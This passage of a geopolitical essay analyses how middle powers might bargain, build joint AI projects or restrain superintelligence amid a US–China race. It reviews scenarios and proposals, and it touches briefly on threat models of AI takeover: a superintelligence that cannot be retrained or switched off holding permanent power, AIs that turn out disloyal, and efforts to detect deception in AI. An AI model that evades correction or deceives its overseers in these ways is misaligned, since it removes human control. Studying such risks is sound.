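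Leicht looks for bottlenecks further down the supply chain. An AI might design a new medicine, but companies still have to test and manufacture it, and European, Japanese and Korean companies are good at both. More countries could gain bargaining power this way than through chipmaking. It would give them little influence over an intelligence explosion, though, because a developer doesn't need a drug factory to improve its models.

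The case for adoption depends on good models remaining easy to get. *The Great AI Game*, a paper from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, describes a "rubber-band dynamic" in which open models repeatedly close the gap with the frontier within months. Countries can then get AI that is good enough for most purposes without training their own. The paper adds that this may not last, because the leading companies are trying to make their models harder to copy.

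The Foundation for American Innovation's paper, which Leicht wrote with Dean Ball, lists guaranteed access among the problems adopters still have to solve. Three months later, Leicht predicted in *Cut Off* that access to frontier AI would soon be "scarce and selective". A country that has rebuilt its hospitals and ministries around an American model would lose more if somebody turned that model off. The developer would not want to lose such a valuable customer, but the June order came from the government, which does not depend on that revenue.

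### Pax Silica and the room to hedge

The United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition for AI supply chains, in December 2025. It offers partners privileged access to chips, minerals and computing power. Voronoi's *The AI Cold War* (2026) lists Japan, Australia, Chile and Kazakhstan among the members. China responded in July 2026 with the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It admits almost any country that will sign, and it promises finance for infrastructure and a voice in setting rules. By late August about ninety countries had joined one or the other.

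The clearest obligation of Pax Silica's members is to limit their ties with China. The US State Department told the Associated Press that a country cannot be a trusted partner while "substantively engaging" in initiatives that promote a competing vision (Chan and Tang, 2026, *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn*). The statement does not define "substantively". Kazakhstan's AI minister went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica and three weeks later was in Shanghai, where the country became a founding member of the rival organization, WAICO. In late October, Chan and Tang still described Kazakhstan as belonging to both. Either founding WAICO does not count as substantive engagement, or Washington has chosen not to enforce the condition.

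Kazakhstan is useful enough to both the United States and China to explain why each tolerates its ties with the other. It has critical minerals and cheap electricity, an investment deal worth up to $10 billion that involves Nvidia, and record Chinese investment. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the Associated Press that China has to court such "swing countries" because, unlike the United States, it lacks a strong network of allies. Other experts in the same report think these countries may not be able to choose freely for much longer.

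Being forced to choose between the United States and China might hurt these countries less than they fear. García-Herrero (2026), in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, argues that governments can restrict the spread of hardware but not software, which crosses borders too easily. The Saudi company Humain, for example, has bought Nvidia's chips and built a platform on a Chinese open model. A country could leave WAICO, keep buying American chips and still download Chinese models. Japan is firmly on the American side, but the foreign policy scholar Takahiro Tsuchiya expects it to accept cheaper Chinese models for low-risk uses. Pax Silica would end such hedging only if Washington also made its partners give up Chinese software.

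Hedging can also give a country influence over AI rules. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) finds that South Korea, Singapore and India delay commitments, align with different partners on different issues, and mediate between competing systems of AI governance. These tactics suit negotiations that last years. In a nine-month takeoff, a government that delayed would soon have nothing left to negotiate about, and its only hedge would be the chips and models it already had.

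### The Vassal's Wager

Siding with a superpower becomes a much larger gamble if the race ends in superintelligence. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) argues that the leader in an intelligence explosion would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could overpower every other country. Middle powers that can neither keep up nor stop the race on their own could still support a superpower and hope for good treatment afterwards, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager".

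The ally gains only if four conditions hold. Its patron must develop superintelligence first and keep control of it. The race must not lead to a major war, a real danger because a superpower that sees itself losing may attack while it still can. The patron must then respect the ally's sovereignty when nothing compels it to. Reed's summary of the Leicht interview gives examples of what a dominant power might want from a weaker country, such as land, a military base or a natural resource.

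Suppose, for illustration, that the patron has a 60% chance of winning, and that if it wins, there is a 70% chance that it has kept control of the AI. Suppose also that if it has done both, there is a 75% chance that war has been avoided, and that if all three hold, there is a 60% chance that it respects the ally. The ally's chance of a good outcome is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.6, or about 19%. For that chance to exceed 50%, the four figures would have to average more than 84%.

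Aligning with a superpower may still be the best choice despite the low number, since the alternatives may be worse. An uncontrolled AI or a superpower war would harm neutral countries as well, so the 0.7 and the 0.75 apply to them too if the odds are the same whichever superpower wins. If the winner, whoever it was, had a 30% chance of respecting a neutral country, that country's chance of a good outcome would be 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.3, or about 16%. On these invented figures, aligning adds only three percentage points, and helping one side to race could easily subtract more than that by making war or loss of control more likely.

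The argument depends heavily on the assumption that AI capability decides nearly everything. If progress levels off before AI can automate its own research, wealth, armies and alliances continue to matter, and an ally keeps some means of defending itself. The paper treats that case separately and makes no detailed forecast for it. The paper also assumes the superpowers do not agree to restrain themselves. The gamble therefore describes a race like the one in *AI 2027* well, but not every future in which a country sides with the United States.

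### Chips in exchange for access

A proposal published in May 2026 by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets out what US allies could bargain for. It assumes that the United States needs allied democracies to be sure of beating China. Under the proposal, Britain, the rest of Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would help the United States win. In return, they would insist that their companies can buy frontier AI on the same terms as American ones and that their militaries get comparable access.

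Access might be enough to keep these countries prosperous. AI creates economic value in combination with factories, workers, specialist knowledge and established brands, most of which are outside the United States. In a hypothetical split where AI companies kept 20% of the gains and owners of such assets outside the United States received 70% of the rest, those owners would get 56% of the total. Such a split would stop being plausible if AI-run robots could build new factories anywhere, and Forethought itself forecasts that by default the United States might produce 99% of the world's output.

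The plan includes several ordinary ways to secure access, such as hosting data centers, buying large shareholdings in AI companies and supporting American foreign policy. It also includes an unusual threat. If Washington refuses access, the allies should be willing to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Forethought admits this is far outside what governments would consider today, but expects that to change as they realize how much AI matters for national security.

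The obvious flaw in such a deal is that the United States could take the chips, develop superintelligence and then stop honoring its side. Forethought proposes giving the allies kill switches on American data centers, an idea it credits to the AI Futures Project. If the United States withdrew access, the allies could destroy the machines.

The second stage of the plan is a fallback in case the allies lose their economic and military weight anyway. They would demand that American developers train superintelligence to refuse any order to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. This would not limit how rich the United States could become. Forethought acknowledges that the commitment would bind only if Americans could not retrain the AI, switch it off or build a stronger one without the restriction, which amounts to giving the AI permanent military and political power. Foreign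 inspectors would also have to verify this, which would in effect mean predicting who would win a war between the AI and the American government. The plan's more modest demands, such as publishing the rules that military AI follows and designing it to obey international law, seem much easier to get.

### Whether the threat would work

The allies' threat to sell to China is weakest for their most advanced technology, because American export law can restrict sales of ASML's EUV machines, TSMC's chips and Korean memory. Taiwan also has reason not to strengthen China, which claims its territory. Most of these governments could withhold goods from the United States, but few could sell the most important ones to China instead.

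China also has less to offer them than the plan requires. Its best models trail the American ones by eight to ten months, according to independent tests that Dragoman cites, and it does not have enough good AI chips for itself. The leading Chinese models are free to download, so no country has to trade chipmaking machines for them. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, access to Chinese AI would be worth bargaining for, but it would depend on one government's permission, as access to American AI does now.

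A milder threat is easier to believe. Leicht suggests that the allies could keep expanding their supply of equipment and selling it only to the American side, in return for a share of the finished chips. If refused, they could limit the supply. This would inconvenience Washington but would be far less hostile than arming its rival. Japan and the Netherlands won a moderate concession, an exemption from American equipment rules, in December 2024 without threatening to change sides.

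The United States could still retaliate in ways unrelated to AI. Leicht lists tariffs, an end to intelligence sharing and reduced support for Ukraine. The United States could also cut off chips, or the AI coding agents that a foreign developer would need to work at a competitive speed. A government that stopped exports to protect its access to AI might lose that access immediately, along with military protection.

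China has shown that it can respond quickly. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government used an emergency law from the early Cold War to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, because it feared losing technology and production to China. Nexperia makes most of its chips in Europe but sends most of them to China for packaging. Within days, the Chinese government blocked exports from Nexperia's factories there, and carmakers began to run short of chips. At the end of October, Donald Trump met Xi Jinping, and the White House announced that China would let shipments resume. The Dutch government suspended its order on November 19.

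The Dutch position at ASML is much stronger than it was at Nexperia, whose chips are cheap and have other makers. But China could put pressure on the Dutch without an equivalent of ASML, because it controlled a later step in Nexperia's production. Its use of that control hurt manufacturers in several countries, and those manufacturers then wanted the dispute to end. The United States and China also settled much of the dispute between themselves. A middle power that cut off chipmaking equipment should expect the same treatment from either of them.

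Suppliers can bear retaliation more easily if they act together, but each has a reason to leave the group. Washington could offer South Korea guaranteed access to frontier models if it keeps shipping memory, and the Korean government would have to weigh that offer against its loyalty to the Dutch. Leicht observes that Britain, South Korea and Japan still feel fairly confident about their separate relationships with the United States, which makes such an offer more tempting.

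*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a sequel to the paper on the Vassal's Wager, proposes a treaty. Members would agree in advance which kinds of AI research cross a red line and what penalty follows, from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation. They would all impose the penalty at once so that no member faced retaliation alone. The treaty would take effect when its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia easily meet the first condition but have less than a tenth of the world's people. They would need India, or several other large countries that have less to contribute to an export ban.

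Even if they acted together, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay the superpowers only for a limited time. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* expects the superpowers to build their own supply chains in "a handful of years". That looks too fast for Chinese EUV, which Low and colleagues and UBS both forecast to be at least a decade away. The United States is closer, since it already makes the light sources. A ban on new chipmaking machines would therefore be most useful as a threat if takeoff lasted roughly two to five years, which is long enough for the ban to reduce the supply of chips but perhaps too short for the United States to replace ASML.

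The same timing makes Forethought's kill switches hard to obtain. Washington would have most reason to accept them while it still needed allied chips, but few governments would then believe that they needed the power to destroy American data centers. By the time they did, American developers might have enough chips to finish the race without allied supplies.

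## Joint projects by groups of middle powers

Allies that bargain for access still depend on somebody else's AI. A group of middle powers could instead build its own frontier model, host so many data centers that American developers relied on it, or try to stop everyone from building superintelligence. These projects need different members, because a frontier model requires money and researchers, hosting requires land and electricity, and stopping superintelligence requires control over something the superpowers cannot do without.

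### A frontier model built by several countries

The optimistic case for building a model comes from Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 that includes the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They compare four ways for a middle power to get frontier AI: buying access to closed models, downloading open ones, supporting a national champion, or building a model with other countries. They argue that only a joint project can produce a competitive model and protect its members' independence at an affordable cost.

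The project would start with computers that Europe already has or plans to build, including five gigafactories that the group expected by 2027. The gigafactories will now open in 2028 at the earliest, so most of the computing power would arrive late. Data centers in different countries can share some of the training, but the group concedes that concentrating computing power still has an advantage and proposes a few core sites.

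The group's count of 87 top researchers with ties to countries other than the United States and China is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from a Google Scholar list of the 100 most-cited people tagged "machine learning". Citations accumulate over a career, so the list favors people known for older work. The count also doesn't show how many of the 87 could train a frontier model today.

Abecassis and colleagues borrow their governance model from CERN, the European physics laboratory, and from Airbus. Members would contribute money, computers, data or staff and receive rights to the models in return. Governments would oversee the project, and appointed managers would run it without seeking consensus on every decision. The founders would decide later whether to license the models, publish them or run them centrally. This leaves a major question open, since publishing the weights would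 give the technology to every non-member too.

The group gives no total budget. Its projections for 2028 imply about $27 billion for one leading cluster and one training run, but a developer also needs staff and many more runs. The group hopes that better methods can replace some of the spending, and cites DeepSeek and Mistral. Both companies came close to the frontier cheaply, but they haven't shown that a developer can take the lead that way.

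### What $500 billion would buy

In June 2026, days after the American order against Anthropic's models, *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimated that a serious joint project would cost about $500 billion over four years. Leicht considers such a project a last resort that makes sense only if frontier AI proves decisive and the United States proves too unreliable to supply it.

| Item | Leicht's estimate |
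|---|---|
| 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips in secure data centers (5–6 GW) | $275–300 billion |
| Rented chips and public supercomputers, until those open | $25 billion |
| Electricity, grid connections and power stations | $13 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| American AI coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |
| Subsidies and payments to keep political support | $80 billion |

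The project would have about seven founders, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 other staff. Leicht wants most of the engineers to come from American developers, because they would bring those companies' techniques with them. He calls this "somewhat legal industrial espionage" and warns that it will work less well as companies divide their research into sealed-off teams.

The five American companies that will spend more than $700 billion this year would spend the project's whole budget in under nine months. Leicht thinks that comparison is misleading, because those companies also run AI for billions of customers. He compares the project with a single American developer instead, and by that standard it may be too small. If a Blackwell chip is worth 2.5 H100s, 3 million of them equal 7.5 million H100s. That is almost half of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025, but only 3% of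 the total at the end of 2028 if the stock grows 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may have averaged as much as 8% of the worldwide total each in 2025. Buying newer chips later would help, and Leicht admits that his numbers could be off by a lot.

Washington could stop the project by refusing to license the chips. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which members would respond to blocked chip sales by withholding EUV machines, raw materials and, if South Korea has joined, memory. He hopes this would lead Nvidia to lobby for the sales to continue.

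This protection is weaker than it sounds. He thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia are the most likely to join. Britain, Japan and South Korea would probably rather protect their own relations with Washington. Without South Korea, the group would have ASML's machines but little memory to withhold. An American ban on chip exports would stop the project's growth immediately, while a ban by the group on exports of new EUV machines would still leave the world with more than 90% of its expected compute after a year. Nvidia plans more than a year ahead and might take the threat seriously, but an American government that expected to win the race within months would have less reason to.

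### Whether a close follower is enough

Staying a few months behind the leaders would be much cheaper than matching them, but Leicht rejects this option. Leicht argues that if Washington keeps the best models to itself, a follower can't study them, and being second won't protect anyone. If Washington lets companies sell them abroad, buying them is easier than developing similar ones.

Abecassis and colleagues also doubt that following the leaders will stay cheap. Security agencies may block the release of powerful open models, and the leaders' profits pay for the next generation of models. They say open models trail closed ones by more than six months in general and by three months for some capabilities.

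Leicht's dilemma leaves out temporary interruptions like the 19-day suspension of Anthropic's models. A follower is useful during such interruptions, though a downloaded open model would meet many of the same needs for much less money. Leicht concedes that followers slightly weaken American developers' leverage, and he favors encouraging followers through ordinary economic policy.

He is right about an intelligence explosion, in which a follower would fall further behind every month. A follower can therefore protect a country against an unreliable supplier but not against a rival about to reach superintelligence.

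A project that follows the frontier might also provoke a fight with Washington. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht considered a project that published models four months behind the frontier. American companies would have only four months to sell each new model before a free one undercut it, and American officials would worry about terrorists getting the same capabilities.

Replying to Leicht in *The Future's Not Set*, the Substack writer guywj proposes that the coalition first pool its chokepoints to bargain for access to American models, and build its own only if that fails. The United States could break up either effort by making separate offers to members, so it is better to find out whether they stay united on the cheaper one before spending $500 billion. The drawback is the delay, which Leicht expects to add about $100 billion to the price every six months.

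Brookings proposes starting with Noetra's work on AI for robots and factories rather than with frontier AI. Governments would commit to buying jointly developed systems for power grids, railways and hospitals, where a Chinese supplier may be unacceptable at any price. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. One percent of that would be €20 billion, twice the maximum public funding for the gigafactories, and it would recur every year.

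Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had a product, a balance sheet and binding orders, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and never produced a competitor to the American companies. A joint project modeled on Airbus could make its members less dependent without much affecting who builds AGI.

### Hosting for the American side

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies, including the United States, to build AI infrastructure together. To find out what attracts companies, they modeled the value of a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries. The model includes revenue, taxes and the costs of construction, chips, electricity and staff over twelve years, plus the value of the business at the end. Money that arrives later counts for less. An American data center is worth roughly $10 billion in the model.

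A one-year delay in opening the data center costs its owner $543 million. This is less than a quarter of the roughly $2.4 billion the site would earn in a year at full capacity, because a late opening postpones revenue instead of eliminating it. The delay still costs more than doubling the electricity price ($441 million) or losing typical state tax breaks ($338 million), so governments that want data centers should speed up permits and grid connections before they offer subsidies.

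The exact figures may be unreliable. In the model, the first six months of delay cost $353 million and the next six only $190 million, with no obvious reason for the difference. The ranking of countries also changes easily.

| Change to the model | Effect on the ranking of ten countries |
|---|---|
| None | UAE first, United States second, India fifth, Germany last |
| American projects open nine months sooner | United States first |
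| American projects open a year later | United States fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India |
| Indian projects open a year sooner | India second |
| War delays Emirati projects by a year and a half | UAE fourth |
| War delays Emirati projects by a year and raises building and insurance costs | UAE sixth, 7.8% below the United States in value |

Small changes can outweigh the differences between countries. The Emirates' advantage over the United States is 3.5%, while a 5% rise in revenue adds 8.5% to a data center's value. Individual projects also differ far more than the national averages do. OpenAI had the first 147 megawatts of its Texas site running in thirteen months, while Colt, an American company, took six years after buying land in Mumbai to open a 100-megawatt data center. Even 100 megawatts is now too small to train a frontier AI model, so these estimates are a better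 guide to where companies will run their AI than to where they will train it.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a bloc of countries that host data centers to OPEC, the group of oil exporters. They think that even a single-digit share of the world's compute would give such a bloc power if it could credibly threaten to switch that compute off. But OPEC's members own their oil, whereas most host countries would not own the chips. American companies would also avoid building in countries that had agreed to threaten them, so a bloc could gain this power only if its members attracted the data centers first and coordinated later.

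The coalition is meant to keep most AI compute in democracies, although the model's most attractive host, the United Arab Emirates, is not one. The coalition would add land, electricity and capital to the American side of a two-player race, but it isn't designed to make threats.

### Restraining superintelligence

The researchers who described the Vassal's Wager want middle powers to stop the race instead of joining it. They propose a treaty that relies on penalties all members impose together.

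The members would first accept limits and inspections much like those in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They would also stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. As more countries joined, those outside would lose more trade. Eventually one superpower might join to weaken the other, which would be left isolated as the last holdout.

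The institute's draft relies on the United States and China to lead. Its first article requires members to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against AI projects in other countries. Under the middle-power treaty, those other countries would at first include both superpowers, so weaker countries would have to enforce the rules against stronger ones.

Penalties would work best early, before the superpowers think superintelligence is near, but few governments would be frightened enough to impose them at that stage. Later, a superpower might accept enormous economic losses for a chance at total victory, and the researchers concede that even complete isolation could then fail. Their treaty therefore treats the most dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so that members may claim a right of self-defense against it. In practice, a few members with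 skilled hackers or missiles would have to attack American or Chinese data centers on behalf of the rest.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht cannot imagine the American government letting another country dictate its AI policy. He attributes the proposal to two AI safety organizations, Conjecture and ControlAI, and praises them for admitting what it would require, including threatening to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure.

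The researchers' best reply is that American tariffs are a minor concern for a government that believes superintelligence could kill everyone, and that even if it doesn't, one superpower will rule the world. That follows, but so far no middle power has acted as if it believed this.

Other proposals try to persuade the superpowers. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), by ControlAI's founder, argues that no country has an interest in AI that could wipe out humanity. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) proposes that Britain use its G20 presidency to seek global safeguards against losing control of AI, and accepts that these need American and Chinese support. Persuasion is more realistic than sabotage, but it leaves the decision with the American and Chinese governments.

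### What could break a coalition

The members of any group would have unequal stakes. An export ban would cost the Netherlands and Taiwan far more than Canada. In a joint AI project, Brookings expects the usual European disputes over who hosts the computers, whose company leads and who gets the jobs. It proposes giving members rights in proportion to their contributions and deciding by supermajority, so that no single country can block the others. Leicht would also make members commit money and infrastructure irrevocably. That could work for a frontier project, but not for a promise to refuse export licences, because a government can start issuing them again at any time.

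Free riding is a much bigger problem for a treaty to prevent superintelligence than for a joint project to build a model. A group that builds a model can deny it to countries that haven't paid, but a successful treaty protects every country, including those that kept trading with the superpowers throughout. The proposed trade barriers against non-members are meant to make staying out costly, but they would have little effect at first, when most of the world was still outside the treaty.

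Speed is a problem even for well-funded projects. Leicht thinks the joint developer might deploy a frontier model within two years of being set up if things went well. He points out that Germany built gas import terminals within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis, but that was one government building something familiar. If the takeoff lasted nine months, only a coalition that already existed could do much.

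The United States would probably respond first with attractive offers. Leicht gives the example of Britain, which Washington could tempt away with large data centers and an exemption from export controls. Brookings thinks Washington might put conditions on chip licences and cloud contracts for the countries that stayed, or put pressure on them through security ties. It advises the group to present its work as strengthening shared supply chains. That might convince Washington if the project were railway software, but not if its purpose were to build a model that Washington can't switch off.

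A third racer could also make the race more dangerous. It would be one more developer that might lose control of its AI or have its weights stolen, and the leaders would have less room to slow down with another competitor close behind. Abecassis and colleagues reply that their project would make safety a goal, attract researchers who care about it and push other developers to improve. Having several governments in charge should also make it harder for one of them to misuse the AI. But a project trying to catch up in two years would be under heavy pressure to skip tests. The danger is small while the project lags far behind and grows if it catches up, although its members would then at least have something to offer in negotiations over a slowdown.

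### What governments had agreed by late 2026

Actual cooperation in 2026 was mostly about security. In April, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the country would work on AI security with middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that she also said this should not be seen as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States. In June, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, G7 leaders discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", but the G7 includes the United States.

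Britain then made agreements with individual countries. In August it signed a *Joint Declaration of Intent* with Ukraine on an AI partnership (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). In October it renewed a partnership with Canada (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). The British and Canadian governments will share information about the risks and capabilities of frontier models, work together on technical standards, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated testing. The partnership could help both governments notice that AGI is close, at very little cost, but it gives them no new power over the companies that build it.

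Canada has also moved closer to Europe. It is the first country outside the EU to join SAFE, a €150 billion defense buying program. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* presents this as an advantage for Canadian firms. Governments could use a similar arrangement for the joint AI purchases that Brookings recommends. McElroy (2026) suggested in *As Trump’s America goes it alone on AI, middle powers must find a workaround* that the search for an alternative to American AI was guiding Mark Carney's visit to Europe in September.

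In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) found that middle powers increasingly saw the need to cooperate, and it urged Britain to help. A month earlier, Brookings had explained why multinational coordination on the scale it wanted had not happened.

Many middle powers also joined Pax Silica, the American-led coalition for AI supply chains. By September it had 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union, which joined in late June after France dropped its opposition. In August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling countries they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter. The likely target was China's rival organization, but Brookings points out that the draft does not mention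 China and could equally apply to a joint project by America's allies.

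## How adding other countries changes a scenario

Three sets of scenarios published since July 2025 give other countries a larger role than *AI 2027* does. European and other governments hold summits, run AI projects or control parts of the supply chain. In nearly all the scenarios, however, the United States, China, an American company or the AI itself still determines the outcome.

### Scenarios with more countries in them

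*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment article by Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil, describes four possible worlds. They differ in whether progress at the frontier is fast or slow, and whether the "frontier premium", the gap between the best AI and open or cheap alternatives, is high or low. The article calls these worlds Chokepoint World, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Adopt for Advantage.

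Chokepoint World, where progress is fast and the gap is large, is the closest to *AI 2027*. The best developers learn to stop rivals from copying their models, the American lead over China grows quickly, and Washington restricts who may use the most powerful systems. The article describes early signs of this in June 2026, when the American order cut off governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks after Anthropic had extended Mythos access to them. A middle power's best chance in such a world may be a position in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to exclude it. Winter-Levy and the coauthors think such leverage is useful in almost every future, and most useful in the ones that threaten middle powers most.

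In this scheme, other countries adapt to AI and can change only how much of it they get, not how it develops. This is an important omission, because a South Korean ban on memory exports would slow progress, which is one of the scheme's two variables.

*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) presents the second set, which came from a workshop that Canada's government and the think tank CIGI held in Ottawa in March 2025. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from industry took part. The scenarios combine five speeds of progress, two answers to whether people can control AI, and three possible numbers of frontier developers (many, one each in the United States and China, or a single leader). The organizers chose five of the 30 combinations, mostly extreme ones that they thought governments neglected.

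Countries other than the United States and China play minor roles in these five scenarios. In one version, five companies control superintelligences, two in the United States, two in China and one in an unnamed country. In another, government projects in Europe and the Middle East are still behind when the American and Chinese ones succeed. In a third, several governments jointly control a single superintelligence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that joint control might protect even citizens of democracies better than national control, because members with real military power could stop any one member from seizing the system.

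No third government makes a decision that moves the world from one of these scenarios to another, mainly because of an assumption that anyone who controls a superintelligence has "effective omnipotence" over anyone who doesn't. If that is right, other countries can matter only before someone controls one. The participants worried about what would happen afterward, and the risks they listed include the leading nations annexing territory.

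Other countries play the largest role in the five scenarios that Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) set out in *Advanced AI*. Their employer, the Brussels-based Centre for Future Generations, says they listed 25 factors and kept the nine that mattered most to big decisions and depended least on one another. They turned each factor into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, which gave 512 (2<sup>9</sup>) possible sets of answers. They discarded the sets that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and revised the drafts with 20 experts, but did not estimate how likely each scenario was.

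Two of the nine questions are about the US-China rivalry, and another is about a treaty among at least 20 countries or regions. None of the nine is about a third country acting alone. The longer list included a disruption of Taiwan's chip supply, but the team defined it as something China does to Taiwan and left it out of the nine.

Each scenario has two endings:

| Scenario | What other countries do | What separates the two endings |
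|---|---|---|
| The Plateau | A company in one EU country almost catches up in 2025; the EU later resists limits on open models | Whether an American company's largest training run pays off |
| Big AI | Europe lags by 12–18 months and tries to tighten its data rules | Whether American companies exploit everyone's dependence on them |
| Diplomacy | Britain and Canada organize a summit; the EU pledges 35% of its gigafactories' compute to safety research | Whether an American company learns to detect deception in AI |
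| Arms Race | Europe protests against American export rules; Britain and India try to broker a pause | Whether China invades Taiwan or only blockades it |
| Take-off | Europe adopts Chinese open models and leads work on biosecurity | Whether the AIs turn out to be loyal |

None of the five scenarios reaches a different ending because of a third government's decision. Arms Race shows why. In its version of 2027, the United States uses its foreign direct product rule to stop European companies from selling chipmaking tools and spare parts to China. The president of the European Commission is furious and hints in public that a secret American AI project exists. Washington threatens to withdraw American AI products from Europe, and the Europeans soften their statements. Parts of the scenario have aged well. Since it was written, Congress has taken up the MATCH Act, and in June 2026 Washington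 showed that it could cut off foreign users in a day.

Other countries shape what happens after the split. In one ending of Arms Race, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan leads to a nuclear standoff and then a truce that neither side can verify. The EU and several neutral countries station auditors at data centers and chip factories. The auditors gain authority with each new crisis, and by 2029 the EU has won the right to build its own advanced AI, arguing that it needs to understand the technology to monitor it. The world settles into three blocs. Of these scenarios, this one makes the strongest case that third countries matter, but they gain this influence only after the nuclear standoff.

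Diplomacy between the US and China can hinder safety research in other countries. European academics and safety institutes help make AI controllable in the scenario's good ending, but in the bad ending they can't get the best models because the US and China have agreed not to release them.

The 20 experts who advised the Centre for Future Generations included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, as well as Cass-Beggs and da Mota. People who read and criticize each other's drafts are likely to leave out the same things, so the three sets and *AI 2027* are not separate confirmations of the two-player picture.

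### Exercises with real players

Role-playing exercises offer some protection against this, since the author doesn't choose what every government does. But most give third countries little chance to affect a race. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, everyone plays an American official, so foreign governments can do only what is in the script. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarizes four runs of one of these exercises, Robot Insurgency, in which the players form a National Security Council committee that advises the president.

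*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises run by RAND's European branch, one each with senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members facing a simulated AI crisis. Britain's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila helped develop the program. The exercises are good practice for the governments concerned, but neither RAND design has Dutch and American officials bargaining with each other, so neither can show whether the United States would give in to a Dutch threat.

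In December 2025, CSDS (2025), a research center at a Brussels university, published the results of a simulated war over Taiwan. The Europeans began cautiously and gradually became involved through industry, logistics and sanctions. Their main contribution was to keep an American-led coalition supplied. The exercise was not about AI, but its result supports the premise that allies eventually follow the United States, at least once a war has started.

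*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on years of running Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build transformative AI. The organizers observed that the runner-up is likely to feel justified in attacking the leader. Unless a treaty already protects other states' autonomy, any country not allied with the winner could see the winner's AI as a threat to its existence. The organizers, who live in Britain and the United States, have become more accepting of a Chinese victory, provided that an agreement protects Western states' autonomy. Third countries could promote such a treaty even if they own no chips, but they would still need the likely winner to sign it.

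### *AI 2027* with chips in Abu Dhabi

Each of the three thought experiments below changes one thing in *AI 2027* and keeps the rest of the story the same. They can show how much the scenario depends on its small cast.

Suppose first that one of OpenBrain's six gigawatts of compute is in Abu Dhabi in late 2026. This is a high estimate, because the real Stargate UAE was due to open with only 0.2 gigawatts that year.

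At least three parties would have to guard the site. OpenBrain would protect the software, the Emirati police would control the gates, and the Emirati and American militaries would have to share air defense. The Emirati government could still cut the site's power, Iran could send drones as it did in March 2026, and Chinese hackers could attack the site as they could any American one.

Losing a sixth of its compute would set OpenBrain back roughly four weeks, or somewhat more if a shortage of chips also slowed its research. According to the Centre for Future Generations, *AI 2027* projects that the leading company's compute grows 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, OpenBrain would replace the lost compute in about 54 days of normal growth. The setback would be about half as long because *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to compute. Losing a site the size of Stargate UAE's first phase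 would set the company back about five days.

Washington could also make up the difference. In August 2027, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's compute and other American companies have 50%. A sixth of OpenBrain's share is 3.3% of the world's total, so the government could replace it by taking a fifteenth of the other companies' compute. Losing that sixth would therefore do little to weaken the case for a two-player model.

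The Emirati government would also have good reason not to shut down the data centers. Chatham House notes that a junior partner has few options if the superpower's priorities change, and the US government could retaliate by stopping the next shipment of chips. The Emirates would more likely ask for early access to OpenBrain's best model, which would only slightly change how the benefits are distributed.

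An attack on a data center in Abu Dhabi could change the scenario's ending even if the lost chips hardly mattered. In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders consider attacking American data centers but would have to strike American soil. A missile strike on Abu Dhabi would be a serious act of war against the Emirates, but it might not bring the same American response as an attack on the United States. China could use such a strike as a warning, or Iran could attack for its own reasons and start a crisis that neither Washington nor Beijing planned.

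The compute itself would matter only if OpenBrain had far more of it in the Gulf, used it for research and had no spare capacity at home. The race would also have to be close. Four weeks is a small part of OpenBrain's six-month lead in mid-2026, but it could be decisive if the lead had shrunk to a month.

### *AI 2027* with better-informed allies

In the second thought experiment, the British government finds out in May 2027 what Agent-3 can do and tells the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments. By August they are ready to demand access to the model, and they threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and memory if Washington refuses.

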